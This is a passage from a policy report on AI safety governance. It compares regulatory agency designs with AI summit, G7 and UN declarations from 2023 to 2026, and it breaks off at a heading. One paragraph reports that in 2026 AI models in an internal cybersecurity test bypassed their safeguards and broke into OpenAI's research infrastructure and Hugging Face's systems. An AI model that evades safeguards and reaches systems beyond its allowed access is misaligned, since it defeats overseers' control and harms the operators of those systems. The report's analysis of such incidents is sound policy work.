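Political priorities had also shifted, and a separate safety agency would have faced the same Congress and voters. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* counts the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified. Offshore regulation was a substantial topic at 22 of them between 1982 and 1995. In the 14 years before the spill, only one hearing dealt substantially with regulation, and it was mostly about drilling on land. In Gallup polling, Americans prioritized the environment over economic growth by almost four to one in 1990, but by early 2010 growth was ahead by 15 percentage points.

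Little in the offshore accident record pointed to a spill as large as Deepwater Horizon. In the 35 years before 2010, offshore operations in federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels of oil. The Deepwater Horizon well released an estimated 4.9 million barrels in three months. Years without a serious accident are therefore weak evidence that a regulator can prevent a rare disaster, in AI as well as in offshore drilling.

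The Interior Department announced the breakup of MMS a month after the explosion. By October 2011 three agencies had replaced it, one each for revenue, leasing and safety. Carrigan found that this changed little in how the staff worked together day to day. The commission viewed the early stages of the reorganisation more favourably, calling it a "significant improvement" that still left deeper problems. Congress soon lost interest, and the number of hearings on regulation, which had risen to 13 in 2010, fell to 3 in 2012.

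### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Investigators studied NISA and MMS because of disasters, and the AEC is famous because Congress abolished it. Such cases cannot show how many agencies with mixed mandates perform well, so Carrigan looked for a measure that also covered successful agencies.

Carrigan used ratings of almost every federal programme that White House budget examiners in the George W. Bush administration produced with agencies between 2002 and 2008. Each rating included a score from 0 to 100 for whether the programme had achieved its goals. He averaged these scores across each agency's programmes, giving more weight to those with more funding. He classed an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

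| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 |

The gap between mixed agencies and all the others was 9 points. It was about 9.5 points both when Carrigan adjusted for funding and experts' ratings of how conservative or liberal each agency was, and when he instead compared agencies within the same department. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2 to 17 points. Carrigan puts the benefit of separation at about 20% of the average mixed agency's score. But he compared different agencies at one time, not the same agency before and after a split. Governments may also give mixed mandates to agencies whose work is already harder, and he accepts that this kind of complexity may explain part of the gap.

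Carrigan found that the regulatory and other programmes of mixed agencies did about equally badly, averaging 49.0 and 48.2 respectively. This is the most surprising result, because under the multitask model regulation should suffer while the other work does well.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the dilution argument, but it isn't decisive. The ratings measured success against goals that agencies had helped to set, so a mixed agency could score well by setting easy safety goals, which would itself be a form of dilution. The ratings also covered every kind of regulation, and only some of it concerned safety. They may also be politically biased, because the examiners worked for a Republican president and agencies with more conservative reputations scored higher. Carrigan adjusted for this, but moving from a fairly liberal agency to a fairly conservative one added 11 points,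 more than the penalty for a mixed mandate.

Doing several kinds of work does not seem to be enough to lower an agency's performance. Carrigan ran the same test on six other types of programme, such as grants, loans and research. Only one type, services that federal staff provide directly, was linked to significantly lower scores when combined with different work. In a survey he also used, 29% of civil servants in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. This confusion about goals explained less than half of the performance gap.

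*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the people or organisations their programmes dealt with. If the same is true of AI, a digital ministry's performance would suffer less from covering broadband, privacy and AI safety than from courting an AI company as an investor while testing that company's models for danger.

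### The costs of splitting

The coordination problem that Biber describes had already occurred in offshore oil. Before 1982, two agencies shared responsibility for managing it, and they sometimes duplicated each other's work and sometimes both overlooked the same task. The Interior Department put leasing and safety regulation into one division of MMS to solve this problem, and breaking up MMS risked bringing it back. Carrigan argues that after a disaster, reformers notice the conflict between goals and forget why the tasks were combined.

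Congress was more selective after the 2008 financial crisis. Critics wanted to take bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, but its current and former chairmen argued that supervising banks gave it information it needed for monetary policy. Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve and created a vice chairman to oversee it. It moved consumer protection, which critics said several financial regulators had neglected, into a new bureau with no other task. That bureau was formally part of the Federal Reserve but had its own head. A government could similarly give its AI safety unit a senior leader and a protected budget without moving it out of the digital ministry.

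Unlike most AI bodies, the American nuclear and oil regulators and NISA also oversaw physical sites, and their governments could stop an operator from building or drilling without permission. When Congress split the AEC, it gave the new regulator the power to license reactors. The first AI safety institutes had no comparable power, and independence would not give it to them. They are more like Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which was advisory. In terms of technology, the AEC is the best match for AI regulators because it was writing rules for an industry that barely existed. Offshore drilling was an established business, although deep-water wells were new.

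None of these bodies was an international forum. A UN dialogue has no inspectors and grants no licences, so the evidence on budgets and capture has little bearing on it. The AEC's approach to writing rules is more relevant, because diplomats can also weaken a safety commitment in advance to avoid discouraging an industry.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Separation also carries a danger, because legislators can close a body that stands alone. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on the effects of new technologies. The office had expert staff and a clear task, but no power over anyone. After the Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 with a promise to shrink government, they withdrew the office's funding, and it closed in September 1995.

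Closing the office saved about $22 million a year, a tiny share of a federal budget of more than a trillion dollars. But the cut was easy to make and easy to point to, because the office had its own budget line and no company needed its approval to operate. A unit inside a larger agency can also lose its funding, as the offshore regulators did, but it is harder to abolish in a single vote. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so a legal basis does little for an advisory body without funding.

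The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also a separate body, and it survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s, according to Wellock and Boyle. Its licensing role helped, because closing it would have meant finding someone else to issue the licences reactor owners needed. The Department of Energy, which had a much broader mandate, also survived.

Technology assessment returned to Congress inside a broader organisation. In 2002 the GAO, which audits the whole federal government, began a trial of similar studies, and in 2019 it set up a permanent science and technology team. The work was more secure at the GAO, but Congress had gone without it for seven years.

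## What summit and G7 declarations say about safety, 2023 to 2026

International forums mostly produce texts. Governments have issued five main declarations on AI since 2023, and the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, has added its own. Severe risks were prominent in the first declaration but had lost most of that prominence by early 2026. They regained it in November 2026, in a text that only a few governments signed. Such texts are good evidence of attention and specificity, but they are poor evidence of capacity or authority because they are not legally binding.

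### Five declarations compared

Britain called the first summit to plan "the safe development of frontier AI", according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). The summit produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) followed six months later.

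The next two hosts renamed the event. Paris held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris* quotes the main priorities of its closing statement. New Delhi held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published its declaration. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 came from a separate meeting that President Macron organised.

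Length in the table is the number of words in the English body text, excluding headings, annexes and signatories. Hyphenated terms count as one word. The rate for "safety" includes proper names such as "AI Safety Summit" but excludes "safe". For the 2025 Paris statement, the table lists only the priorities and signatories.

| Text | Length in words | "Safety" per 1,000 words | Hazards named | Main actions promised | Signatories |
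|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 1,135 | 10.6 | Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, loss of control, disinformation, bias | Joint research on frontier risks, risk-based national policies, more safety summits | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 682 | 11.7 | None specifically | Support for safety institutes and for the G7 code of conduct | 10 countries and the EU |
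| Paris statement, February 2025 | Not counted | Not counted | Market concentration, among its priorities | Work on jobs, sustainability, competition and coordinated governance | About 60, without the US and UK |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 891 | 0 | Demands on energy and natural resources | Voluntary platforms, guidance and training | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
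| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 877 | 4.6 | Cyber and CBRN misuse, loss of control, removal of safeguards | Common evaluations, shared findings, shutdown mechanisms, channels for whistleblowers | 6 or 9 governments and 9 or 10 companies, depending on the list |

How often these texts use the word "safety" is a poor measure of how much they address it. The Seoul Declaration scores highest but names no specific hazard. Three of its eight uses of "safety" are in the names of other events or documents, and three more are in the phrase "safety, innovation and inclusivity". The Paris Declaration of 2026 scores less than half as high, although nearly all of its commitments concern severe risks, because it tends to use terms like "evaluation" and "loss of control" instead.

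The zero for New Delhi is misleading in a different way, because the declaration covers part of what engineers mean by safety under the term "robust". Its section "Secure and Trusted AI" describes "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as the foundation for trust and economic benefits. A robust system keeps working in unexpected conditions.

But the passage doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks. The full declaration uses "voluntary" ten times in under 900 words.

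A better measure of attention is the share of words in paragraphs mainly about safety, security or frontier risks. That share is 41% for the Bletchley Declaration, 23% for Seoul and 11% for New Delhi. The three commitments in the Paris Declaration of 2026 take up 67% of its text, and most of the rest introduces them. Deciding what a paragraph is mainly about takes judgement, but the gaps are wide enough that another reader would probably rank the declarations in the same order.

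Leaders' declarations can also understate what a summit agreed on safety, as the vague wording of the Seoul declaration does. Ministers at Seoul issued their own statement with a separate section on safety. The version from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", including those of frontier models. Leaders also attached the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) to their declaration.

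### Why two governments refused to sign in Paris

Safety was one of several goals in the 2025 Paris statement, which called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Its other priorities included avoiding market concentration, shaping the future of work and making AI sustainable. About 60 signatories endorsed it, including China, India and Germany, but the United States and Britain did not sign.

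A British spokesperson told CNBC that the statement did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security" and lacked practical clarity on global governance, which supports the dilution argument. But Britain may also have disliked what the text did contain. Euro2day's *ΗΠΑ και Βρετανία δεν υπέγραψαν τη διακήρυξη για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* reports that a source close to the government called the wording "too restrictive".

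Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" to prepare for AI's safety threats, as TRT World reported in *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*. Some participants still regarded it as part of the safety series. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, described the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called the event "the third summit on AI safety", according to The Logic. Nobody had formally removed safety from the agenda, so a government could sincerely believe it was still there.

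### The G7 from Hiroshima to Évian

The G7 is a useful comparison because its membership did not grow. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes the group as mostly enthusiastic about AI from 2016 to 2018, although its leaders also promised to encourage companies to address safety, bias and misuse. ChatGPT changed the tone, and in 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

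The code covers severe risks in some detail. It asks developers to test for biological threats, check whether a model could replicate itself, and invest in cybersecurity and safety research. It also covers broader matters, such as respect for intellectual property. G7 documents in 2024 still paired opportunities with risks, and even a policy paper on AI and tourism spent several pages on the risks.

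The leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity, issued in Canada in June 2025, does not use the word "safety". Kraus found that it mostly leaves out the risks of AI malfunction and misuse. The main risks it raises are AI's effect on power grids and the exclusion of some people from the technological revolution. It does not mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological threats. An annex sets out how to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI.

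The next summit, at Évian in France in June 2026, is harder to classify. A few days before, the French and Canadian leaders agreed to work for "robust coordination on AI safety" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Macron told the closing press conference that the G7 leaders had unanimously adopted nine statements, according to a transcript from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group. None of the AI passages that follow amounts to a general agreement on frontier safety.

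One of the nine called on technology firms to provide "safe, secure and age-appropriate experiences", as quoted in Al-Monitor's *G7 leaders applaud Iran opportunity, host AI chiefs* (2026). The text is about children online, which is safety in the broad sense. Its content was fairly specific. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists chatbots that adapt their language to children and coordinated action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. Évian was a success for safety under the broad definition, but a count of severe risks would leave out most of these measures.

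In its statement on growth, the G7 (2026) responded to "the rapid advancement of capabilities of frontier artificial intelligence models" by asking finance ministers and central bank governors to study the consequences. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, they were to work with regulators and cybersecurity experts and cover financial stability, productivity and labour markets. Finance officials have power over banks but no particular expertise in biological weapons or loss of control.

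Leaders discussed frontier AI more directly over lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026) calls the lunch the second formal session with business leaders at a G7 summit in 52 years. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere told the Associated Press that "the consensus was we need something" (KSAT, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, 2026).

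The G7 Research Group found that digital commitments made up a smaller share of the total at Évian than before, but thought their substance more than made up for it. That judgement gives generous credit to a conversation over lunch. Such a conversation can prepare an agreement, but participants can't be held to one until it is written down.

In September and October 2026, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the other G7 governments to create a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The United States declined to join a statement with the other six and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News in *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). An anonymous White House official called the plan vaguely defined and worried it would create unnecessary bureaucracy. After the ministers' call on 20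 October, France could publish only its own summary as chair, noting that the ministers had considered such a group.

One member's refusal was enough to stop the proposal, even though it had the narrow focus that critics of digital forums might want. It involved only seven governments, and safety did not have to compete with other subjects such as broadband or jobs.

### What survived the wider agenda

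The promises companies made at Seoul were still being cited in 2026, after several changes of agenda. The Seoul Declaration notes these Frontier AI Safety Commitments in connection with the "particular responsibility" of frontier developers, and the Paris Declaration of 2026 lists them among the foundations for its own work. It also lists the Hiroshima process, more than a year after the G7 issued a statement without the word "safety". These citations do not prove that companies kept their promises, but they save negotiators from starting again.

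The *International AI Safety Report* has lasted better than any declaration. The UK government told Parliament that the report, announced at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was meant to build a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. It continued through the Paris and New Delhi summits. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope, dropping topics such as bias and privacy, in the same month that the New Delhi Declaration covered seven themes. Safety work can therefore become more specific while political declarations become vaguer, as long as the work has its own editors and mandate.

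The New Delhi summit added several voluntary initiatives, most of which concern access and adoption, including a charter on spreading AI more widely and a collection of successful uses. The Trusted AI Commons is the main one with a clear connection to safety, since developers in any country could adapt its tests and tools to local conditions. A hospital, for example, might use them to check whether a model works in its patients' language. But the declaration does not require frontier model developers to use the Commons.

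Bletchley's plan for "future international AI Safety Summits" did not last. Governments kept meeting, but each host chose its own summit's purpose. A scientific report can keep the same purpose from year to year more easily than a series of summits with changing hosts.

### The case for a wider agenda

Supporters of the change did not see it as abandoning safety. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier defended the approach on behalf of India and France, which co-chaired the 2025 Paris summit. Over seven months, their working group of 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations looked for consensus through a "broad lens" that included safety frameworks, ethics guidelines, technical standards and public policy. Covering only frontier risks would have left out rules that many of these governments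 were already writing.

India made a stronger argument as host in 2026. The New Delhi Declaration says that AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity", and that countries first need affordable connectivity and digital infrastructure. A government without either loses immediately by missing out on useful technology, while preventing the misuse of frontier models falls mostly to others. In Paris, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had also called for global standards that "address risks and build trust".

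The wider agenda also attracted more governments. Ninety countries, including the United States, China and Russia, supported the New Delhi declaration, compared with 28 for the Bletchley declaration. This broader support may help if a later agreement needs every state to take part.

However, the New Delhi declaration commits its signatories to very little. Under the theory of issue linkage, states without frontier developers should accept safety duties in return for help with skills and computing power. The declaration contains neither half of that bargain, since it has no safety duties and its offers of help are mainly platforms and guidance that signatories "take note of". The wider agenda may one day make such a bargain possible.

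The Bletchley Declaration is a better example in favor of breadth, because it combined several agendas without becoming vague. It welcomed help for developing countries and listed human rights, fairness and privacy among the issues to address. It also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration covered frontier risks in their own paragraphs and gave them a separate plan of work, so the other topics did not displace them.

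### Who signed the Paris Declaration of 2026

Two official lists of signatories disagree. Government.nl lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office named six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and also counted four civil society organisations.

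The declaration was open to new signatories and the Dutch list appeared slightly later, so the other three governments may have joined by then. But the Dutch list omits Sakana AI of Japan, a company on the Canadian list, which is odd for an update. The nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to the French presidency's account in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Someone may have counted attendees as signatories. Only six of the nine governments are therefore certain to have signed.

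Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI are on neither. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but neither the US nor China signed.

The commitments vary in strength. Governments promise whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise to support independent evaluation is weaker because it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must fit existing arrangements.

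Governments only "recognize the need" for clarity on legal responsibility for large-scale damage, and ABC Color's account overstates this as a commitment. On reporting serious incidents, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The declaration returns to a narrow subject. France kept other topics out by giving them separate texts. Journal du Net reported in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) that France planned a charter on protecting children from AI for the Paris Peace Forum, which opened the next day, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to join. Macron spoke of children, democracy and national security as three parts of one problem. The separate texts do not imply that he thought child safety less important, since a shared text might have served both topics badly.

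The American and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, along with Brazil, India, Kenya and others. In 2026, companies partly took the place of absent governments. This makes the new text more direct, because Bletchley could only "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, and several have now made promises in their own names. But the commitment to follow strict safety standards depends on national authorities, and the United States, which has the most authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did not join.

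The signatories still wanted growth, and they describe their ambition as laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain hoped to raise safety during its G20 presidency in 2027, which would return the subject to a forum with a very broad agenda.

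### Why safety faded and then returned

The breadth of the agenda only partly explains how much each declaration says about safety. It fits New Delhi, where trustworthiness was one of seven themes and received about a seventh of the attention or less. But the G7's prosperity statement mostly neglected safety, even though it dealt only with AI and had only seven national governments behind it. The Bletchley declaration named the hazards clearly, even though it had four times as many countries behind it and covered a long list of other concerns. The number of topics or signatories mattered less than what the host and the most powerful participants wanted.

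The change of US administration seems to explain the later texts better. Under President Biden, the United States supported the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Under President Trump, it joined the G7 prosperity statement and the New Delhi Declaration, neither of which contains the word "safety". It refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, which calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and did not sign the 2026 Paris Declaration.

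The pattern covers only six texts, and safety may not have been the objection. In 2025 the United States gave no clear reason for objecting. An official from a signatory country told the Financial Times that Washington disliked the multilateral language, Euro2day reported. Hosts may also have left out words they expected the Americans to reject. Only the earlier drafts could show whether safety language was the problem.

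According to Kraus, one reason the word "safety" had become a liability is that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. They can cite the Hiroshima code, which touches on misinformation, diversity and climate change as well as biological threats. The administration's AI Action Plan accordingly attacked "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". When a text combines severe risks with politically divisive ones, opponents of including the divisive ones can reject the whole text. Philosophical defenders of the broad definition of safety do not have to face this problem.

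The administration did treat some models as dangerous, though. Days before the Évian summit, it ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign nationals on national security grounds. Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". Washington seems to object to handling frontier risks jointly, which would explain why it refused a small G7 group as readily as a large summit statement.

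Industrial competition was affecting policy before Trump's election. Late in 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and argued for self-regulation. Eighteen months earlier, France had proposed covering such models. Since then, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister, had warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". France had also begun planning its AI Action Summit before the U.S. election.

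By the time of the summit, European leaders were openly worried about falling behind. Macron wanted France to "resynchronize with the rest of the world" by simplifying its procedures, and the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen complained of "too much overlapping regulation", as eWeek reported in *US and UK Decline 'Inclusive and Sustainable' Paris AI Summit Declaration*. Von der Leyen announced plans to mobilise €200 billion for AI. These positions did not depend on American pressure, although the two reinforced each other.

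But competition cannot explain why France then led the campaign for safety in 2026. Its industrial ambitions had not shrunk, and at Évian Macron promised more money for French AI. France may have hoped that shared testing and security cooperation would also give it access to American models. Leaders there discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use these models for cyber defence. A European government that feared losing access had a commercial reason to cooperate on safety as well as a public one.

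The other possible reason is that the danger had become easier to see. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI later announced that models in an internal cybersecurity test had bypassed their safeguards and entered the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems (topontiki.gr, *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, 2026).

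The French campaign began before the July break-in. G7 ministers had agreed in May to discuss AI safety and risk evaluation, and the Évian lunch took place in June. The break-in probably made the campaign more urgent and influenced its content. The Paris Declaration covers "AI control incidents" and asks developers to be able to shut down models during internal use, which is where the break-in began. Neither Bletchley nor Seoul mentions internal use. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the declaration, but weeks earlier, after the break-in became public, the US government had turned down the French proposal for sharing information about such incidents.

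## AI safety in the United Nations digital process

The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states and deals with many digital issues besides AI, so if a broad mandate dilutes attention to safety, the effect should be easy to find there. Between 2024 and 2026, the UN addressed AI governance in an agreement on digital cooperation, a General Assembly resolution, a public consultation and a two-day meeting in Geneva. Safety was a named theme of the last three. But the meeting's co-chairs did not include the safety of advanced AI when they listed the points on which participants were converging.

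### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Its five objectives are to close digital divides, widen access to the digital economy, keep the online world open and safe, govern data, and strengthen the international governance of AI. In the third objective, safety means people's safety online, such as protecting children from abuse. The fifth objective, on AI, also covers technical standards and help for developing countries.

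The compact is closer than the New Delhi Declaration to the package deal of bargaining theory, because it combined substantial promises on digital divides and AI governance in one text. But it contained few safety requirements. It provided for a scientific panel to assess AI and a regular meeting, the Global Dialogue, where governments and others could discuss AI governance. A state could join without any duty to test models or report incidents.

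Resolution 79/325 set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, so neither the United States nor China forced a vote. Six months earlier, the United States had refused to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit. The difference may be partly explained by the resolution's limits. Both bodies cover only non-military uses of AI, the Dialogue has no power to make decisions, and the panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it.

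The military exclusion covers more than autonomous weapons. A cyberattack by a country's armed forces is presumably outside the Dialogue's remit, even if they use the same model a criminal would. Some governments still raised defence and security in Geneva, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. South Africa pointed out that AI was entering defence and national security, and Pakistan wanted human oversight in the security domain as well as the civilian one.

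The resolution gives the Dialogue seven themes, lettered (a) to (g). The first is "the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems". The General Assembly had already used the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" in a 2024 resolution, and they do not specify any hazard. The organisers sorted the themes into four clusters, one for each thematic discussion in Geneva. The United Nations website lists the themes in each cluster.

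| Cluster | Themes from the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | (c) social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | (b) capacity gaps; (g) open-source software, open data and open AI models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | (a) safe, secure and trustworthy systems; (d) compatibility of governance approaches |
| Human rights | (e) human rights; (f) transparency, accountability and robust human oversight |

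By a simple count, safety kept roughly the same share of the agenda, going from one of seven themes (14%) to half of one of four clusters (12.5%). The grouping had a larger effect because it spread topics related to frontier risks across sessions. Safety now shared a session with the compatibility of national rules. Human oversight, the theme closest to loss of control, went to the human rights cluster. Open models went to the cluster on divides as a cheap way to get access to AI, although the Paris Declaration of 2026 treats the removal of their safeguards as a risk. This split may not have been deliberate, and human oversight does matter for human rights, but a delegate who wanted to follow frontier risks had to attend three of the four sessions.

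### The review of the World Summit on the Information Society

The UN's other broad digital process began with the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in 2003 and 2005 to discuss how digital technology could help development. The General Assembly completed a twenty-year review of the summit in December 2025. In paragraph 86 of the outcome, it asked a working group of UN agencies to map the UN's AI capacity-building programmes, including fellowships, look for gaps and report to the Global Dialogue.

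On the second day in Geneva, the agencies launched an expanded online catalogue, the UN AI Resource Hub, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The hub lists more than 1,000 AI initiatives. A UNESCO official told the meeting that 66 UN bodies were running 623 initiatives across every region, but that only 87 of these (14%) involved more than one body. There were far more AI tools (508) and research products (498) than entries for training and reporting outcomes (152).

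These figures fit the multitask model, in which organisations favour work they can count. The officials could report the number of initiatives and their 2,468 mentions of countries. They said much less about results, such as how many regulators had learned to evaluate a model. The catalogue may still help safety, since the support includes building regulatory capacity, according to a speaker from the UN Development Programme. But paragraph 86 covers only capacity-building, and safety received no matching inventory or deadline.

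### What the 2026 consultation measured

From January 2026 the organisers of the first Dialogue held consultations and invited anyone interested to send written submissions. They received more than 1,500, or 1,600 according to the transcript of the opening plenary, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

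This is the best-known evidence that governments and the public want different things from the UN, but it is weaker than it looks because the press release omits how many governments replied and how close the rankings were. If 60 governments had taken part, with 31 ranking capacity-building first and safety second and the other 29 ranking them in the reverse order, governments as a group would still have "placed capacity-building first", even though all 60 had safety in their top two.

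The respondents also chose themselves. People who already worry about AI are more likely to write to the UN about it, and well-funded organisations have more staff to write submissions. Even if all 193 member states had each sent one, they would have made up only about 13% of the total. Most UN members are developing countries, while the other groups may have contained many organisations from rich ones. If so, the apparent difference between governments and everyone else could partly be a difference between poor countries and rich ones. Only a breakdown by region could separate the two.

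The result is also hard to interpret because "safety" is a broad term. Respondents were probably ranking the themes in resolution 79/325, since the other priorities that ITU mentions, such as transparency and human oversight, match those themes. The safety theme is "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems", which someone worried about biased hiring software could choose as readily as someone worried about biological weapons. The result therefore shows that many organisations care about safety in the broad sense, but not how many of them want the UN to work on frontier risks.

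The earlier bargaining example assumed that two blocs mainly want computing power and training, and that a third wants safety. The governments' ranking is consistent with that division, since the first two blocs would outnumber the third, but confirming it would require separate figures for states that have frontier developers.

### Whether poorer countries want safety

Statements by delegates in Geneva suggest that poorer countries care about AI safety too, which weakens one explanation for the governments' ranking, that these countries regard safety as a rich country's concern. Pakistan objected that a few states and companies set the standards for trustworthy AI while most of the world has no voice, and it wanted the UN to develop safety norms instead. Its delegate also argued that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess", and that the capacity to evaluate AI is therefore part of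 safety.

That argument weakens the case for treating safety and capacity-building as alternatives. A government that wants its engineers to learn to test models could reasonably have put either first. The argument also gives poorer countries a reason to distrust safety work done elsewhere. Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the safety session, said American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. She warned that whoever owns the computers has more influence over which risks people measure and in which languages.

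Bangladesh went further than most rich countries by calling for binding legal obligations alongside ethical standards. A speaker from the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence asked for legally binding minimum standards for every country. The Centre for Responsible AI, at an Indian Institute of Technology, wanted a system for reporting and investigating AI incidents. Its speaker was standing in for a colleague who could not get a visa in time. Cihon and colleagues had this kind of obstacle in mind when they worried about who can afford to attend.

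Civil society groups also asked for red lines, meaning uses of AI that governments should ban. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* sets out what the groups wanted the co-chairs to include in their summary. It proposes bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. Only the last is clearly about severe misuse in the narrow sense, and a ban on lethal military uses would be outside the Dialogue's scope.

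Another meeting, in Geneva on 8 July, brought together 180 people from different regions and professions. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), they discussed how to make human rights a priority in global AI governance and launched a project on checking for human rights risks when companies design AI products. Those topics are closer to the broad sense of safety than to the narrow one. Like the consultation, these events reflect the views of people who chose to take part. The requests from Mexico and India show that some people in poorer countries want safety rules, but not how common that demand is.

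Governments of developing countries stressed access more when they spoke as a bloc. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main alliance of developing countries at the UN. Japan's statement did not mention human rights either, so the omission did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. *Dialogue as Governance* argues that access to AI technology, together with the ability to govern it, is the only recurring theme on which the UN could deliver commitments.

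Wealth doesn't explain who raised frontier risks either. Ten governments spoke from the floor in the safety session, five from developing countries (Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia, Pakistan and South Africa) and five from richer ones (Australia, France, Japan, Latvia and Lithuania). None mentioned biological or chemical weapons, or an AI system escaping human control. Bangladesh, South Africa and Lithuania mentioned cyber threats. France came closest to the narrow sense of safety when it said some models were leaving the market because they were too dangerous, and asked for independent evaluation of models before release.

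Several of the ten wanted people to keep control over important decisions, such as those Brazil listed on public services, jobs, education, healthcare and credit. A human reviewer can correct an unfair loan refusal, but human review offers little protection against a system that evades its operators.

### The Geneva session

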